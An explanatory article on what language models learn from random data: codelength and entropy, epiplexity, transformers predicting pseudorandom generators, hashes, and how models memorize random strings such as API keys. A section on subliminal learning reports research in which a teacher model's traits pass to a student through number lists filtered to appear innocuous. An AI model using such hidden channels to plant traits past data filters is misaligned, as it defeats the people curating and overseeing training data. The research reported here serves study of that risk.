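# What language models learn from unpredictable data: hashes, keys, random identifiers and noise

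## Unpredictable data and the two things a model can learn from it

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers train these models on very large collections of web pages, books and source code. Most of this text has patterns, from spelling and grammar to facts and programming conventions, and a model that learns these patterns gets better at predicting text it wasn't trained on.

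Some training text has no pattern that helps predict it. Web pages and code repositories contain API keys (secret codes that let a program use an online service), hashes (short fingerprints that software computes from a file), randomly generated identifiers, and text garbled by a faulty conversion. The purest example is a *random string*, whose characters are chosen by chance, so nothing before it helps to predict it. A model can still learn what strings of that kind look like, and it can memorize that particular string.

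### Tokens, loss and codelength

A model handles text in *tokens*, chunks that average four to five characters in the English texts studied in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025). OLMo 2 1B, one of the small open models used in that paper, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. At each position in the training text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make the token that actually comes next slightly more probable. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, ran similar experiments on English in which people guessed the next character from the text so far.

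The penalty at each position is the *codelength* of the token that appears there, $-\log_2 P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 1/2 has a codelength of one bit, a token with probability 1/16 has four bits, and a token with probability 1 has zero. The *loss* is the average codelength over the text. Researchers often state it in nats, which use the natural logarithm; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that a standard method called arithmetic coding can use any model's predictions to compress a text into a file whose size is the sum of the codelengths, to within a bit or two, so training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text.

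How low can the loss go? That depends on the *entropy* of the text, the average number of bits it takes to specify an outcome when the true probabilities are known. A fair choice among $N$ options has an entropy of $\log_2 N$ bits. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the loss of a model $q$ as a sum of two terms:

$$L(q) = H(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{KL}(p_X \,\|\, q_X)$$

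Here $X$ is the preceding text, $Y$ is the next token and $p_X$ gives the true probabilities of $Y$. The first term is the entropy of $Y$ given $X$. It is the *irreducible loss*, the part of the error that no model can remove on data it has not seen. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits incurred because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. More training or a larger model can shrink it.

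Nobody knows the first term exactly for ordinary text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate it at about 0.317 nats per byte for web pages collected in August 2026, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. The central figure is roughly 0.46 bits per character of plain English. The entropy of a random string doesn't need to be estimated, because it is determined by how the string was generated.

### An invented key

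Suppose a service issues keys that consist of the prefix `demokey_` and 32 characters drawn at random from the sixteen hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). In a configuration file, one such key might look like this (the service and the key are both made up):

`api_key = "demokey_9c41e07ab35f62d81e0cf7943ba6285d"`

Each hexadecimal digit is chosen uniformly from sixteen options and so carries 4 bits, which gives the random part of the key 32 × 4 = 128 bits. Four bits per character is nearly nine times the estimated minimum for web text. The key's codelength under a model also depends on what the model has learned about keys of this kind. The table gives the codelength from the prefix to the closing quotation mark for an idealized model that assigns equal probability to every possibility consistent with what it has learned.

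| What the model knows | Codelength in bits |
|---|---|
| The text uses the 95 printable keyboard characters | 269 |
| The prefix as well | 217 |
| Also that only hexadecimal digits follow, up to the quotation mark | 135 |
| Also that there are exactly 32 of them | 128 |
| This particular key | close to 0 |

Knowing the prefix saves about 53 bits, knowing the character set 82, and knowing the length 7. These shared features make up the *format* of the key, and a model that has learned the format saves about 141 bits. (A real model would save a little less, since it cannot reliably predict which service's prefix is coming until the first few characters appear.) The remaining 128 bits are irreducible loss. A tokenizer splits the digits into irregular chunks, which spreads the 128 bits unevenly over the tokens but does not lower the average total.

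More context does not help a model predict a random string either, though it does help with prose. Scheibner and colleagues measured codelength on a large collection of web text and found it still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters of context, so the more of a document a model has read, the better it predicts the rest. But the last digit of the key takes 4 bits to encode, the same as the first, however long the file above it is.

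The best a model can do is give each of the sixteen possible digits a probability of 1/16, for a loss of 4 bits per digit. Any other prediction raises the average loss. If a model puts probability 1/2 on one digit and splits the rest evenly, its loss is 1 bit when that digit appears (one time in sixteen) and 4.9 bits when it does not, for an average of 4.66 bits. Over 32 digits, that adds about 21 bits to the average total loss.

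Delétang and colleagues measured how much such mistakes add to the size of compressed data. They used language models to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia text and a gigabyte of random data, in pieces of 2,048 bytes, without counting the size of the model. Chinchilla 70B, a large model from Google DeepMind, compressed the Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its original size and the random data to 100.8%. Meta's Llama 2 7B reached 8.9% and 103.2%. No model got the random data below 100%, as expected. Three much smaller models trained only on Wikipedia turned the random data into output between 195% and 224% of the original size. Random bytes are equally random for small and large models, so everything above 100% comes from expecting the wrong kind of data. The large models probably avoided most of this excess by adapting within each piece, since Delétang and colleagues attribute the large models' results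 on unfamiliar data to this ability.

### The format and the particular key

A model that has learned the format saves 141 bits on every later key from the same service, including keys not yet issued. Learning the format is therefore ordinary learning, like learning that a closing bracket follows an opening one. Learning a particular key can save up to 128 more bits, but only when that key appears again. A model that had stored 999,999 of the service's keys would predict the millionth no better than a model that had learned only the format.

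Both kinds of learning lower the training loss, but they can be told apart by measuring the loss on fresh data from the same source. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained models on an artificial source in which each token is drawn at random with probabilities that depend on the previous token, so they could calculate the entropy exactly. They used only 2 million training tokens and repeated them many times. In every run, the loss on the training tokens fell far below the entropy, which a model could not achieve by learning only the rules of the source. The loss on unseen sequences reached a minimum and then rose. With abundant data, it rose by at most 0.004 nats after the minimum. The entropy is a lower limit only on the loss for new data, and a model gets below it on its training data by memorizing that particular text.

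### What a low loss proves

If a model gives the invented key a codelength of 10 bits instead of 128, it has almost certainly been exposed to that key before. Grünwald gives the counting argument in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2004). A model's probabilities for all possible keys add up to at most 1, so at most $2^{100}$ keys can have a probability of $2^{-100}$ or more, which means a codelength of 100 bits or less. There are $2^{128}$ possible keys, so the chance that a new random key is one of them is at most $2^{-28}$, about one in 268 million. In general, the chance of saving $k$ bits on a random string by luck is at most $2^{-k}$.

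As Grünwald points out, the bound holds only if the code exists before anyone sees the data. Once a string is known, it is easy to build a code that gives it a single bit, and a model trained on a string is a code built after the string was seen. A large saving therefore suggests that the model has seen the string before, either in training or earlier in the same prompt, where it can copy it. Large savings are also more likely to occur by chance when someone tests many strings. Among a billion fresh keys, three or four could reach the 28-bit threshold by chance, so a search on that scale needs a stricter one.

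Low loss on prose is much weaker evidence of memorization than low loss on a random key. A model may predict the end of a sentence well because it has read that sentence, or because it knows English and the subject. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of asking a model for 2 to the power of 100, whose 31 digits look like a random string. Encoding 31 random digits takes about 103 bits, but a model that can do arithmetic may need almost none for this answer, even if it has never seen the question. To separate memory from skill on ordinary text, Morris and colleagues have to compare the model with a larger reference model trained on much more data, so the result depends partly on how good the reference model is. For uniformly random strings they need no reference model, because the distribution that produced the strings is known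 and leaves nothing to generalize. Subtracting the model's codelength for a 128-bit key from 128 bits gives the number of bits it has memorized about the key, and researchers use calculations of this kind to measure a model's storage capacity.

### Epiplexity

Measured by entropy, a file of random keys contains far more information than a novel of the same length, although a model can learn much more from the novel. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate measure, *epiplexity* (short for "epistemic complexity"), for the structure that a learner can extract from data.

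The definition starts from a two-part code. To send someone a dataset, one can first send a program that describes the regularities in the data and then send whatever details the program leaves open. A longer program may capture more regularities and so shorten the second part, and the best program is the one that makes the total shortest. Finzi and colleagues add a limit $T$ on computing time:

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

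$X$ is the dataset, $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that can assign probabilities to data within the time limit, and $|P|$ is the length of a program in bits. The epiplexity of the data is $|P^{*}|$, the length of the selected program. The second term, evaluated for $P^{*}$, is the *time-bounded entropy*, or random part. The time limit matters because some data looks random only to an observer with limited computing power. Pseudorandom numbers are the standard example.

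For a million different keys from the invented service, the best program contains little more than the instruction "print the prefix, then draw 32 hexadecimal digits". It stays that short whether the file holds a thousand keys or a billion, while the random part grows by 128 bits with every key. Finzi and colleagues prove more generally that the epiplexity of uniformly random data never exceeds a small constant. Their example of data with high entropy and little structure is a configuration file with randomly generated API keys, hashes, file paths and arbitrary true-or-false settings, which they say has "negligible learnable content". They class photographs of animals and the code of a working algorithm differently, because a model has to build up complex features to predict them.

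If a fixed 128-bit key appears a thousand times in the data, writing it out each time takes 128,000 bits. Storing it once in the program takes 128 bits, plus a short reference at each occurrence. Storing a key that occurs only once saves nothing. The two-part code therefore favours storing a random string when it recurs, though we can't use it to work out how many repetitions a real network needs. The program part can also contain particular strings as well as rules, and epiplexity counts 128 bits of either in the same way.

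Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity from a training run. The simplest estimate takes each piece of training data, subtracts its loss under the finished model from its loss when the model first processed it, and adds up the differences. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Random data gives a flat curve and no area. Very simple data gives a curve that drops at once and then stays flat, so the area is small. A file of keys gives a mixture of the two, because the curve drops quickly while the model learns the format and then stays flat at 4 bits per digit. Natural text gives a long, slow decline and a large area.

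Finzi and colleagues call this shortcut a heuristic and acknowledge its weaknesses. It typically gives a value several times larger than their more rigorous estimate, which takes more compute, although the two mostly rank datasets alike. It also works only if the model sees each piece of data once. If the file of keys repeats, the finished model's loss on those keys can fall below 4 bits per digit, and the area then counts memorized keys as structure.

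Even a perfect estimate of epiplexity would measure only the amount of structure learned. Finzi and colleagues note that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any specific task, because the structure may be irrelevant to it. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, showed this with two artificial datasets. The first had a rich repetitive background and few of the cues that the test task depended on, while the second had a plainer background and many cues. A score for total learned structure ranked the first dataset higher in all three training runs, but the second gave better test accuracy in two of them. Li's score used the lowest loss each model reached rather than the area under the loss curve, so the experiment tests the general idea more than epiplexity itself.

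The evidence on the other side is encouraging but limited. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small model on each of five large text sources. Sources with higher epiplexity led to better average scores on seven standard tests, with a correlation of 0.88 across the five sources. *PRECOCIAL* (2026), a study of pretraining on the output of small programs, found a correlation of −0.64 between a program's epiplexity and the model's later error on Wikipedia text, so more structure went with less error. Epiplexity was worse at ranking similar programs from a single search. The final loss on each program's output, which reflects the random content, had almost no correlation with the later error (−0.08).

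## Data that looks random but can be learned

Computers usually make random strings with a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer output. All the keys of the invented service could come from a single 256-bit seed. A predictor with unlimited time could then test every possible seed against the first three keys. Almost certainly only one seed would match, and the predictor could use it to give every later key a codelength of zero. No real computer can try $2^{256}$ seeds, so for any real predictor the keys are as random as coin tosses, provided the generator has no weakness.

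### The next-bit test

Cryptographers make this precise with a definition that Finzi and colleagues build on. A function $G$ that stretches a seed is a secure pseudorandom generator if, for every efficient test $D$,

$$\left|\Pr[D(G(s))=1]-\Pr[D(u)=1]\right| \le \varepsilon(k)$$

Here $s$ is a random seed of $k$ bits and $u$ is a truly random string as long as the generator's output. "Efficient" means that $D$'s running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $k$. The advantage $\varepsilon(k)$ must shrink faster than $1/k^c$ for every $c$, so no efficient test can usefully tell the two kinds of string apart.

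An equivalent definition, the *next-bit test*, goes back to the computer scientist Andrew Yao in 1982. It requires that no efficient algorithm, given the output so far, can guess the next bit noticeably more often than half the time. A language model is an efficient algorithm that predicts the next token from the text so far, so the test applies to it. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such a predictor, $n$ bits of secure output contain almost $n$ bits of randomness and almost no learnable structure, although only the $k$ bits of the seed were chosen at random.

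Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. Their existence depends on that of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and whose existence is also a conjecture. Many generators in everyday software are designed for speed and good results on statistical tests, not for this kind of security. A generator can pass demanding statistical tests and still follow a rule that a predictor can learn.

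### Transformers and weak generators

A *linear congruential generator* is among the simplest. It multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after division by a modulus $m$:

$$x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m$$

With $a=5$, $c=3$, $m=16$ and a start at 1, the linear congruential generator produces 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 and then repeats. The order looks random, but odd and even numbers alternate, so the last binary digit repeats every two numbers. The last two digits together repeat every four numbers, and the last three every eight. Each number can therefore be predicted from the one eight places earlier by copying its last three binary digits and flipping the first.

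In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, only on sequences of this kind. They tested the networks with values of $a$ and $c$ that did not occur in training, so the networks had to infer the rule from the preceding numbers. For a fixed modulus of 2,048, one layer with a single attention head (the component that reads from earlier positions) was enough to do this. Two-layer networks reached 100% accuracy for fixed moduli up to $2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion. The amount of context they needed grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus.

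The small network had learned the periods in the binary digits. Its attention head attended to the position $2^k$ steps back, where $2^k$ was the largest power of two available, and copied the lowest $k$ digits from there. Weaker attention to other positions helped it compute the higher digits. Accuracy rose in steps at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, as the sequence became long enough to use longer periods. When Tao and colleagues masked everything except the strongest attention link, the network could still copy the low digits but lost the high ones. A harder version of the task, which also hid the modulus, required at least three layers. In the network they examined, one head estimated the modulus from the largest numbers seen so far. This method worked for unseen moduli up to $2^{16}$.

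Permuted congruential generators run a linear congruential generator internally, but they are harder to predict because they output only part of its state, after shifting, combining and rotating the bits. Tao and Barkeshli (2025) found in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* that networks could predict these too. With a 16-bit state and 8-bit outputs, networks that specialized in one variant came close to 100% accuracy after 128 outputs. When a network saw only the top bit of each number from a plain linear congruential generator with a 16-bit state, it still predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

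Larger moduli were harder to learn. The context needed for 90% accuracy grew with the modulus $m$ as $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{m}$, from 128 outputs for $m=2^{16}$ to 1,024 for $m=2^{22}$, the largest modulus tested. At $m=2^{20}$, a network trained from scratch was stuck at 4% accuracy when its training budget ran out. To make progress, a network had to be initialized from one trained on a smaller modulus or have easier sequences mixed into its training data.

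The default generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical computing library, is of this type, with a 128-bit state. If the square-root rule held at that size, a network would need about $2^{63}$ outputs, or nine billion billion, to learn to predict it. Yet Tao and Barkeshli cite an attack by cryptographers that recovers the generator's state from 64 outputs, given its constants and at most about 20,000 hours of processor time. A purpose-built mathematical attack can therefore predict numbers that networks trained on examples so far cannot.

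The networks learned even the small generators only under favourable conditions, training on up to four million sequences of consecutive outputs and no other data. Ordinary language-model training doesn't provide such conditions, because keys on the web are scattered over unrelated files and nothing indicates which generator produced them or in what order. Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, prove that transformers that write out intermediate steps can simulate linear congruential generators and the Mersenne Twister, another common generator. But a network that can simulate a generator still has to find its rule during training.

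### Simple rules with unpredictable results

Predictability also depends on how much computation it takes to get from the model's input to what it must predict. Finzi and colleagues tested this with *cellular automata*, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. The model received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

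Three rules gave very different results. Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbour, so 48 steps only shift the row, and the model learned this quickly. Rule 30 copies the left neighbour's value and flips it if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. This is hardly more complicated than Rule 15, but the model made no progress on it. On Rule 54, the loss kept declining slowly during training. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a model that recognizes them can predict part of the outcome without working through all 48 steps.

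In a further experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues had a model generate the intermediate rows instead of predicting the answer directly. With little computing power this did worse than direct prediction, but beyond a certain point it suddenly did better, probably because the model had learned to apply the rule step by step. Chaotic systems such as the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection, resemble rule 54 in that a predictor with limited computing power cannot follow their exact state for long but can learn how often they visit each region.

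The direction of prediction matters too. Over eight steps of rule 30, a model learned to predict the later row from the earlier one as well as is theoretically possible, but it fell short of that limit when it had to recover the earlier row from the later one. Hiding part of the input also made the task harder. Over four steps, the computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

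### Subliminal learning

Lists of numbers from a language model can look just as patternless, but another model trained on them can pick up the first model's traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called *subliminal learning*, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. Their experiment starts with a "teacher" model whose instructions include a trait, such as a love of owls. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical exchange, in which the teacher is asked to continue a short list of three-digit numbers with at most ten more, and replies with 654, 823, 571 and so on. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers. They then train a "student", usually a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction about owls.

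According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

This is consistent with the claim that noise teaches no rule, because the teacher's numbers are samples from a language model, not noise. The instruction about owls slightly changes the probability of each number. A student can lower its loss by matching those probabilities, even though it can never predict the individual numbers well. From uniformly random digits, it could learn only a flat distribution.

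In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of the signal lies in these probabilities alone. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing every number independently with those frequencies, so that no number helps predict the next. In Pythia, a family of small open models, the new lists still passed on 40–92% of the original effect. In OLMo models they passed on only 5–36%, so most of the signal there must lie in the order of the numbers or in their relation to the prompt. In earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

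*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why matching number frequencies can make a model like owls. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to like owls acts on the teacher much like a *steering vector*, a fixed direction added to the network's internal activations. This shifts both the teacher's numbers and its answers about animals. A student that starts from the same network can reproduce the shift in the numbers by learning a similar direction, which also gives it the preference. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, nearly all of the effect on students disappeared. In another model, the same preference corresponds to a different direction and affects numbers differently, which would explain why the trait transfers poorly between models.

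Sharing a teacher's starting parameters makes a student much more likely to pick up its bias, but it isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues compared students trained on numbers from biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. Among Pythia students with the same base model as their teacher, 97% had a stronger preference than every control, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When both the starting parameters and the order of the pretraining data differed, 19% had a stronger preference than every control, still far more than expected by chance, and the median gain was 0.8 points. Some of the strongest transfers between different models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

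In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect arises only when the student is trained with LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. They also found that the effect could nearly disappear when the system prompt used in training was removed. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt but in only 13% without it, close to the untrained model's 9%.

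Feng and colleagues have since refuted the claim about LoRA. With about 26,000 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student named cats 87% of the time after training with the smallest add-on, and 3% of the time after training of all its parameters. But with 500,000 lists, training all the parameters also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of lists did not substitute for adding new ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorize a small set, but that when there are many different lists, learning the distribution they came from becomes simpler. Skills can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on a teacher's written answers to unrelated instructions raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

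### Hash functions

A *cryptographic hash function* turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, which for SHA-256 is 256 bits. It is quick to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to invert. Changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output. Could a model learn the function from enough pairs of inputs and hashes?

No theorem rules out a network learning to predict SHA-256 hashes. The algorithm is public and has no secret seed, so a short program can compute every hash from its input, and a network could in principle contain that program. But the program is hard to find through training, which proceeds by small changes that each lower the loss. With a linear congruential generator, partial knowledge is enough to lower the loss. A network that has learned only that odd and even numbers alternate already saves one bit per number. SHA-256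 mixes its input in 64 rounds, and a network that has worked out only the first 32 still predicts the hash no better than by guessing, so training has no gradual improvement to follow.

There is little direct evidence. *Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds* (2019) covers hash functions cut down to a few rounds, and Tao and Barkeshli leave secure generators to future work. In the closest experiment, 48 rounds of rule 30, which is much simpler than SHA-256, were enough to stop all progress. A model might learn to carry out SHA-256 step by step from its published description, but it would not be learning from the hashes.

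In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. Finding such weaknesses requires analyzing an algorithm mathematically, which is a different task from predicting the next token in a collection of hashes.

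Ordinary training text rarely contains both a hash and its input. A hash on a web page usually appears next to a file name or version number, while the file is stored elsewhere. Without the input, even a model that could compute SHA-256 perfectly would have to guess all 256 bits the first time the hash appeared.

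## What happens during training on a random string

When a random string first appears in the training data, the best a model can do is spread its probability evenly over the permitted characters. How well it predicts the string the second time depends on how training has changed its parameters since the first.

### The push from one token

The network's last layer gives every token $v$ a score $z_v$, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

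$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the next token is $y$, the loss in nats is $L = -\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln \sum_u e^{z_u}$. Its derivative with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v=y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the token that appeared and 0 for every other token. The gradient is thus the predicted probability minus the observed outcome. Training moves each score a small step in the opposite direction. With a learning rate (step size) of $\eta$, the observed token's score goes up by $\eta(1-p_y)$ and every other token's score goes down by $\eta p_v$.

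In this example, strings are made of the letters a to d, each equally likely, and a half-trained model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows how much a training step changes each letter's score, in units of the learning rate.

| Letter | Model's probability | Push if the next letter is c | Average push over many strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.15 |
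| b | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.05 |
| c | 0.2 | +0.8 | +0.05 |
| d | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.15 |

The average push on letter $v$'s score is $1/4 - p_v$, so it disappears once the model gives each letter a probability of 1/4. After that, each new string still pushes its own letter up by 0.75 and the others down by 0.25, but the letter changes from string to string. Over 1,000 different strings, each letter comes up about 250 times, give or take 14, so the pushes on its score add up to about 14 units up or down, compared with 750 for a thousand pushes of 0.75 towards the same letter. Training also pushes down, on average, any letter whose probability has drifted above 1/4, which corrects small imbalances.

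If the model trains on the same string repeatedly, the letter at a given position is the same every time. Suppose that letter is c, the model initially gives it a probability of 1/4, and the learning rate is 1 (far too large for real training, but convenient here). The probability of c rises to 0.48 after one pass, 0.65 after two and 0.75 after three, and its codelength falls from 2 bits to 1.07, 0.63 and 0.42. The updates get smaller as the probability rises, but they all increase it.

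### Shared parameters

A real network does not keep separate scores for each position. It computes all of them from the same parameters $\theta$, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_v \left(p_v - \mathbf{1}[v=y]\right) \nabla_\theta z_v$$

For a fresh random string over four letters, averaging over the possible values of $y$ replaces the indicator with 1/4. If the model already gives each letter probability 1/4, every term is zero. The average update from a fresh random string is then zero for every parameter, whatever the size of the network, although each individual string does move the parameters. This fits the low epiplexity of random data and the finding in *Requential Coding* (2026) that models trained on uniformly random strings can be compressed much smaller than models trained on text.

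Because the parameters are shared, a training step on one string $r$ also changes the loss on another string $s$, by approximately

$$\Delta L(s) \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\theta L(s) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(r)$$

If $r$ and $s$ are the same string, the dot product of their gradients is the squared length of the gradient, so the loss falls. If the strings are unrelated, the product can have either sign, so training on one can lower or raise the loss on the other. The model retains a string if updates from copies of that string lower its loss more than updates from other data raise it.

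In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used Pythia models to measure the cosine of the angle between the update from a piece of training data and the direction that lowers the loss on a given sequence. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. When the update came from the sequence itself, the cosine in the 1-billion-parameter model was 0.3 to 0.4 for sequences that the model could reproduce and that occurred more than five times in the training data. It was about 0.18 for sequences the model couldn't reproduce.

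Updates from other data worked against the frequently repeated sequences for most of training, so the model kept losing part of what it had stored and needed more copies to restore it. Memorized sequences with at most five copies had a cosine of about 0.25 with their own updates and near zero with updates from other data, which would explain why a few copies were enough. Eichin and colleagues examined only 32 sequences of each kind, mostly English prose, so this is indirect evidence about random strings.

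### Guessing, then memorizing

In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed early experiments on random strings, using models with 70 million to 13 billion parameters. They generated 1,024-token strings from alphabets of 2, 4, 7, 13 or 26 lowercase letters, with each letter as one token. They then continued training pretrained models on a single string for up to 100 passes and checked how often the model's most probable token was correct.

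Most models went through two phases. In the *guessing phase*, they learned which tokens occur in the string. Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B took about eight passes to move nearly all their probability to the letters used in the string and divide it evenly among them. Accuracy rose to chance (50% for two letters, about 4% for 26) and stayed there for a while. In the *memorization phase*, the probability at each position concentrated on the correct letter, and accuracy climbed towards 100%.

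The model learns to guess among the string's letters before it memorizes their order because of how the gradients from different positions combine. All 1,024 positions lower the probability of tokens outside the alphabet, so their gradients add up from the start. But the positions conflict over which letter to make more likely. With four letters, about 256 positions favour each one, and most of their effect cancels out until the network can tell the positions apart.

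The Llama 2 models skipped the guessing phase because they could infer the alphabet from about the first 100 tokens of the string. When the alphabet consisted of arbitrary tokens from the whole vocabulary, Llama 2 13B went through a guessing phase too. Models without pretraining went through the same two phases more slowly, as did models trained on the random string mixed with Wikipedia text. The more Wikipedia text there was, the longer they took.

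The models memorized the tokens in no fixed order. For pretrained models, the correlation between a token's position and the pass at which the model first predicted it correctly was between −0.1 and 0.1. In the early passes, they also forgot many tokens they had previously predicted correctly. Some models trained from scratch tended to memorize earlier positions first, with a correlation of up to 0.66.

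The random order makes partial memorization easy to miss, because a test that requires a long exact match can fail on a string that the model mostly knows. A model that knows 90% of the tokens, at random positions, will reproduce only nine in a row on average before its first mistake. At 99%, the average is 99. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on question-and-answer data. The lengths of exact recall nearly followed a geometric distribution, as they would if each further token had the same chance of being right.

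### What the model needs to recall a token

Speicher and colleagues also tested how much of the preceding string a model needs to predict the next token. They kept the last few tokens before a position and replaced everything earlier with random letters from the same alphabet. After 30 passes on a 26-letter string, Pythia-1B could predict nearly every token from a prefix shorter than 5–10% of the string. Further training shortened the necessary prefix.

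The earlier text still affected accuracy, although its exact letters didn't matter. Accuracy fell when Speicher and colleagues filled the earlier text with a single repeated letter, and dropped sharply when they removed it. Halving or doubling the amount of random filler made no difference. The models seem to use the wider context to determine the alphabet and the last few tokens to find their place in the string. GPT-2 and OPT, two older model families that number token positions from the start of the text, relied much more on position. Changing the earlier letters had little effect on them as long as each token kept its position.

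### Learning strings one after another

Speicher and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on 16 or 32 random strings in sequence, with 50 passes on each. The model's accuracy on each memorized string fell once training moved to the next, but it fell more slowly for strings later in the sequence.

The model also got faster at memorizing. The first 26-letter string took 29 passes to reach 99% accuracy, but after fifteen others a new string took only 8. Most of this speedup can't come from familiarity with the alphabet, since the time saved was in the memorization phase. Speicher and colleagues had no explanation. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Jing Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) found that later checkpoints of a model memorize longer stretches even of shuffled text. It suggests that models acquire a general mechanism for storing arbitrary sequences by training on URLs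 and identifiers, which might also explain the speedup here.

### When memorization starts

For a uniformly random string, memorization starts when the codelength falls below the entropy, which is 2 bits per letter in the four-letter example. This marks the end of the guessing phase. For strings with some structure, the starting point depends on the definition, as Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*. They trained models on artificial languages with known grammars and compared three definitions:

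- *Recollection*: the loss on the string falls below a fixed threshold.
- *Counterfactual memorization*: the loss falls below that of a second model, trained for equally long on the same data without the string.
- *Contextual memorization*: the loss falls below the lowest value that the second model reaches at any point in its training.

For a uniformly random string, the second model's lowest possible average loss is the entropy, so the contextual definition agrees with the one for random strings.

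In one test, Mistral-7B trained on three strings that occurred with different frequencies. Under the recollection definition with a threshold of 0.2, the model began to memorize the most frequent string at pass 6, the next at pass 10 and the rarest at pass 12. The other two definitions gave the reverse order. A frequent string shares more grammar rules with the rest of the data, so the second model already predicts it well, and memorization takes longer to improve on that prediction. Ghosh and colleagues note that the order depends on the language.

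The model started memorizing all the strings of a high-entropy language within a narrow range of training passes, but the range was broad for a low-entropy language, where some strings are far more common than others. When its loss on unseen strings of the high-entropy language was lowest, the model had started memorizing nearly all the training strings by the contextual definition but none by the fixed threshold.

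### The disagreement over entropy

In the experiments of Speicher and colleagues, strings from larger alphabets began the memorization phase with lower accuracy but finished it first. Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B memorized the 13- and 26-letter strings completely within 100 passes, but not the 2- and 4-letter strings. To check that the cause was entropy and not the number of letters, Speicher and colleagues used 26 letters throughout and made the letter a more common than the rest. The more they lowered the entropy this way, the longer memorization took. The difference is even larger in bits. A 26-letter string of this length contains about 4,800 bits and a two-letter string 1,024, so the models stored nearly five times as much in fewer passes. (Both amounts are tiny compared with what such models can hold.)

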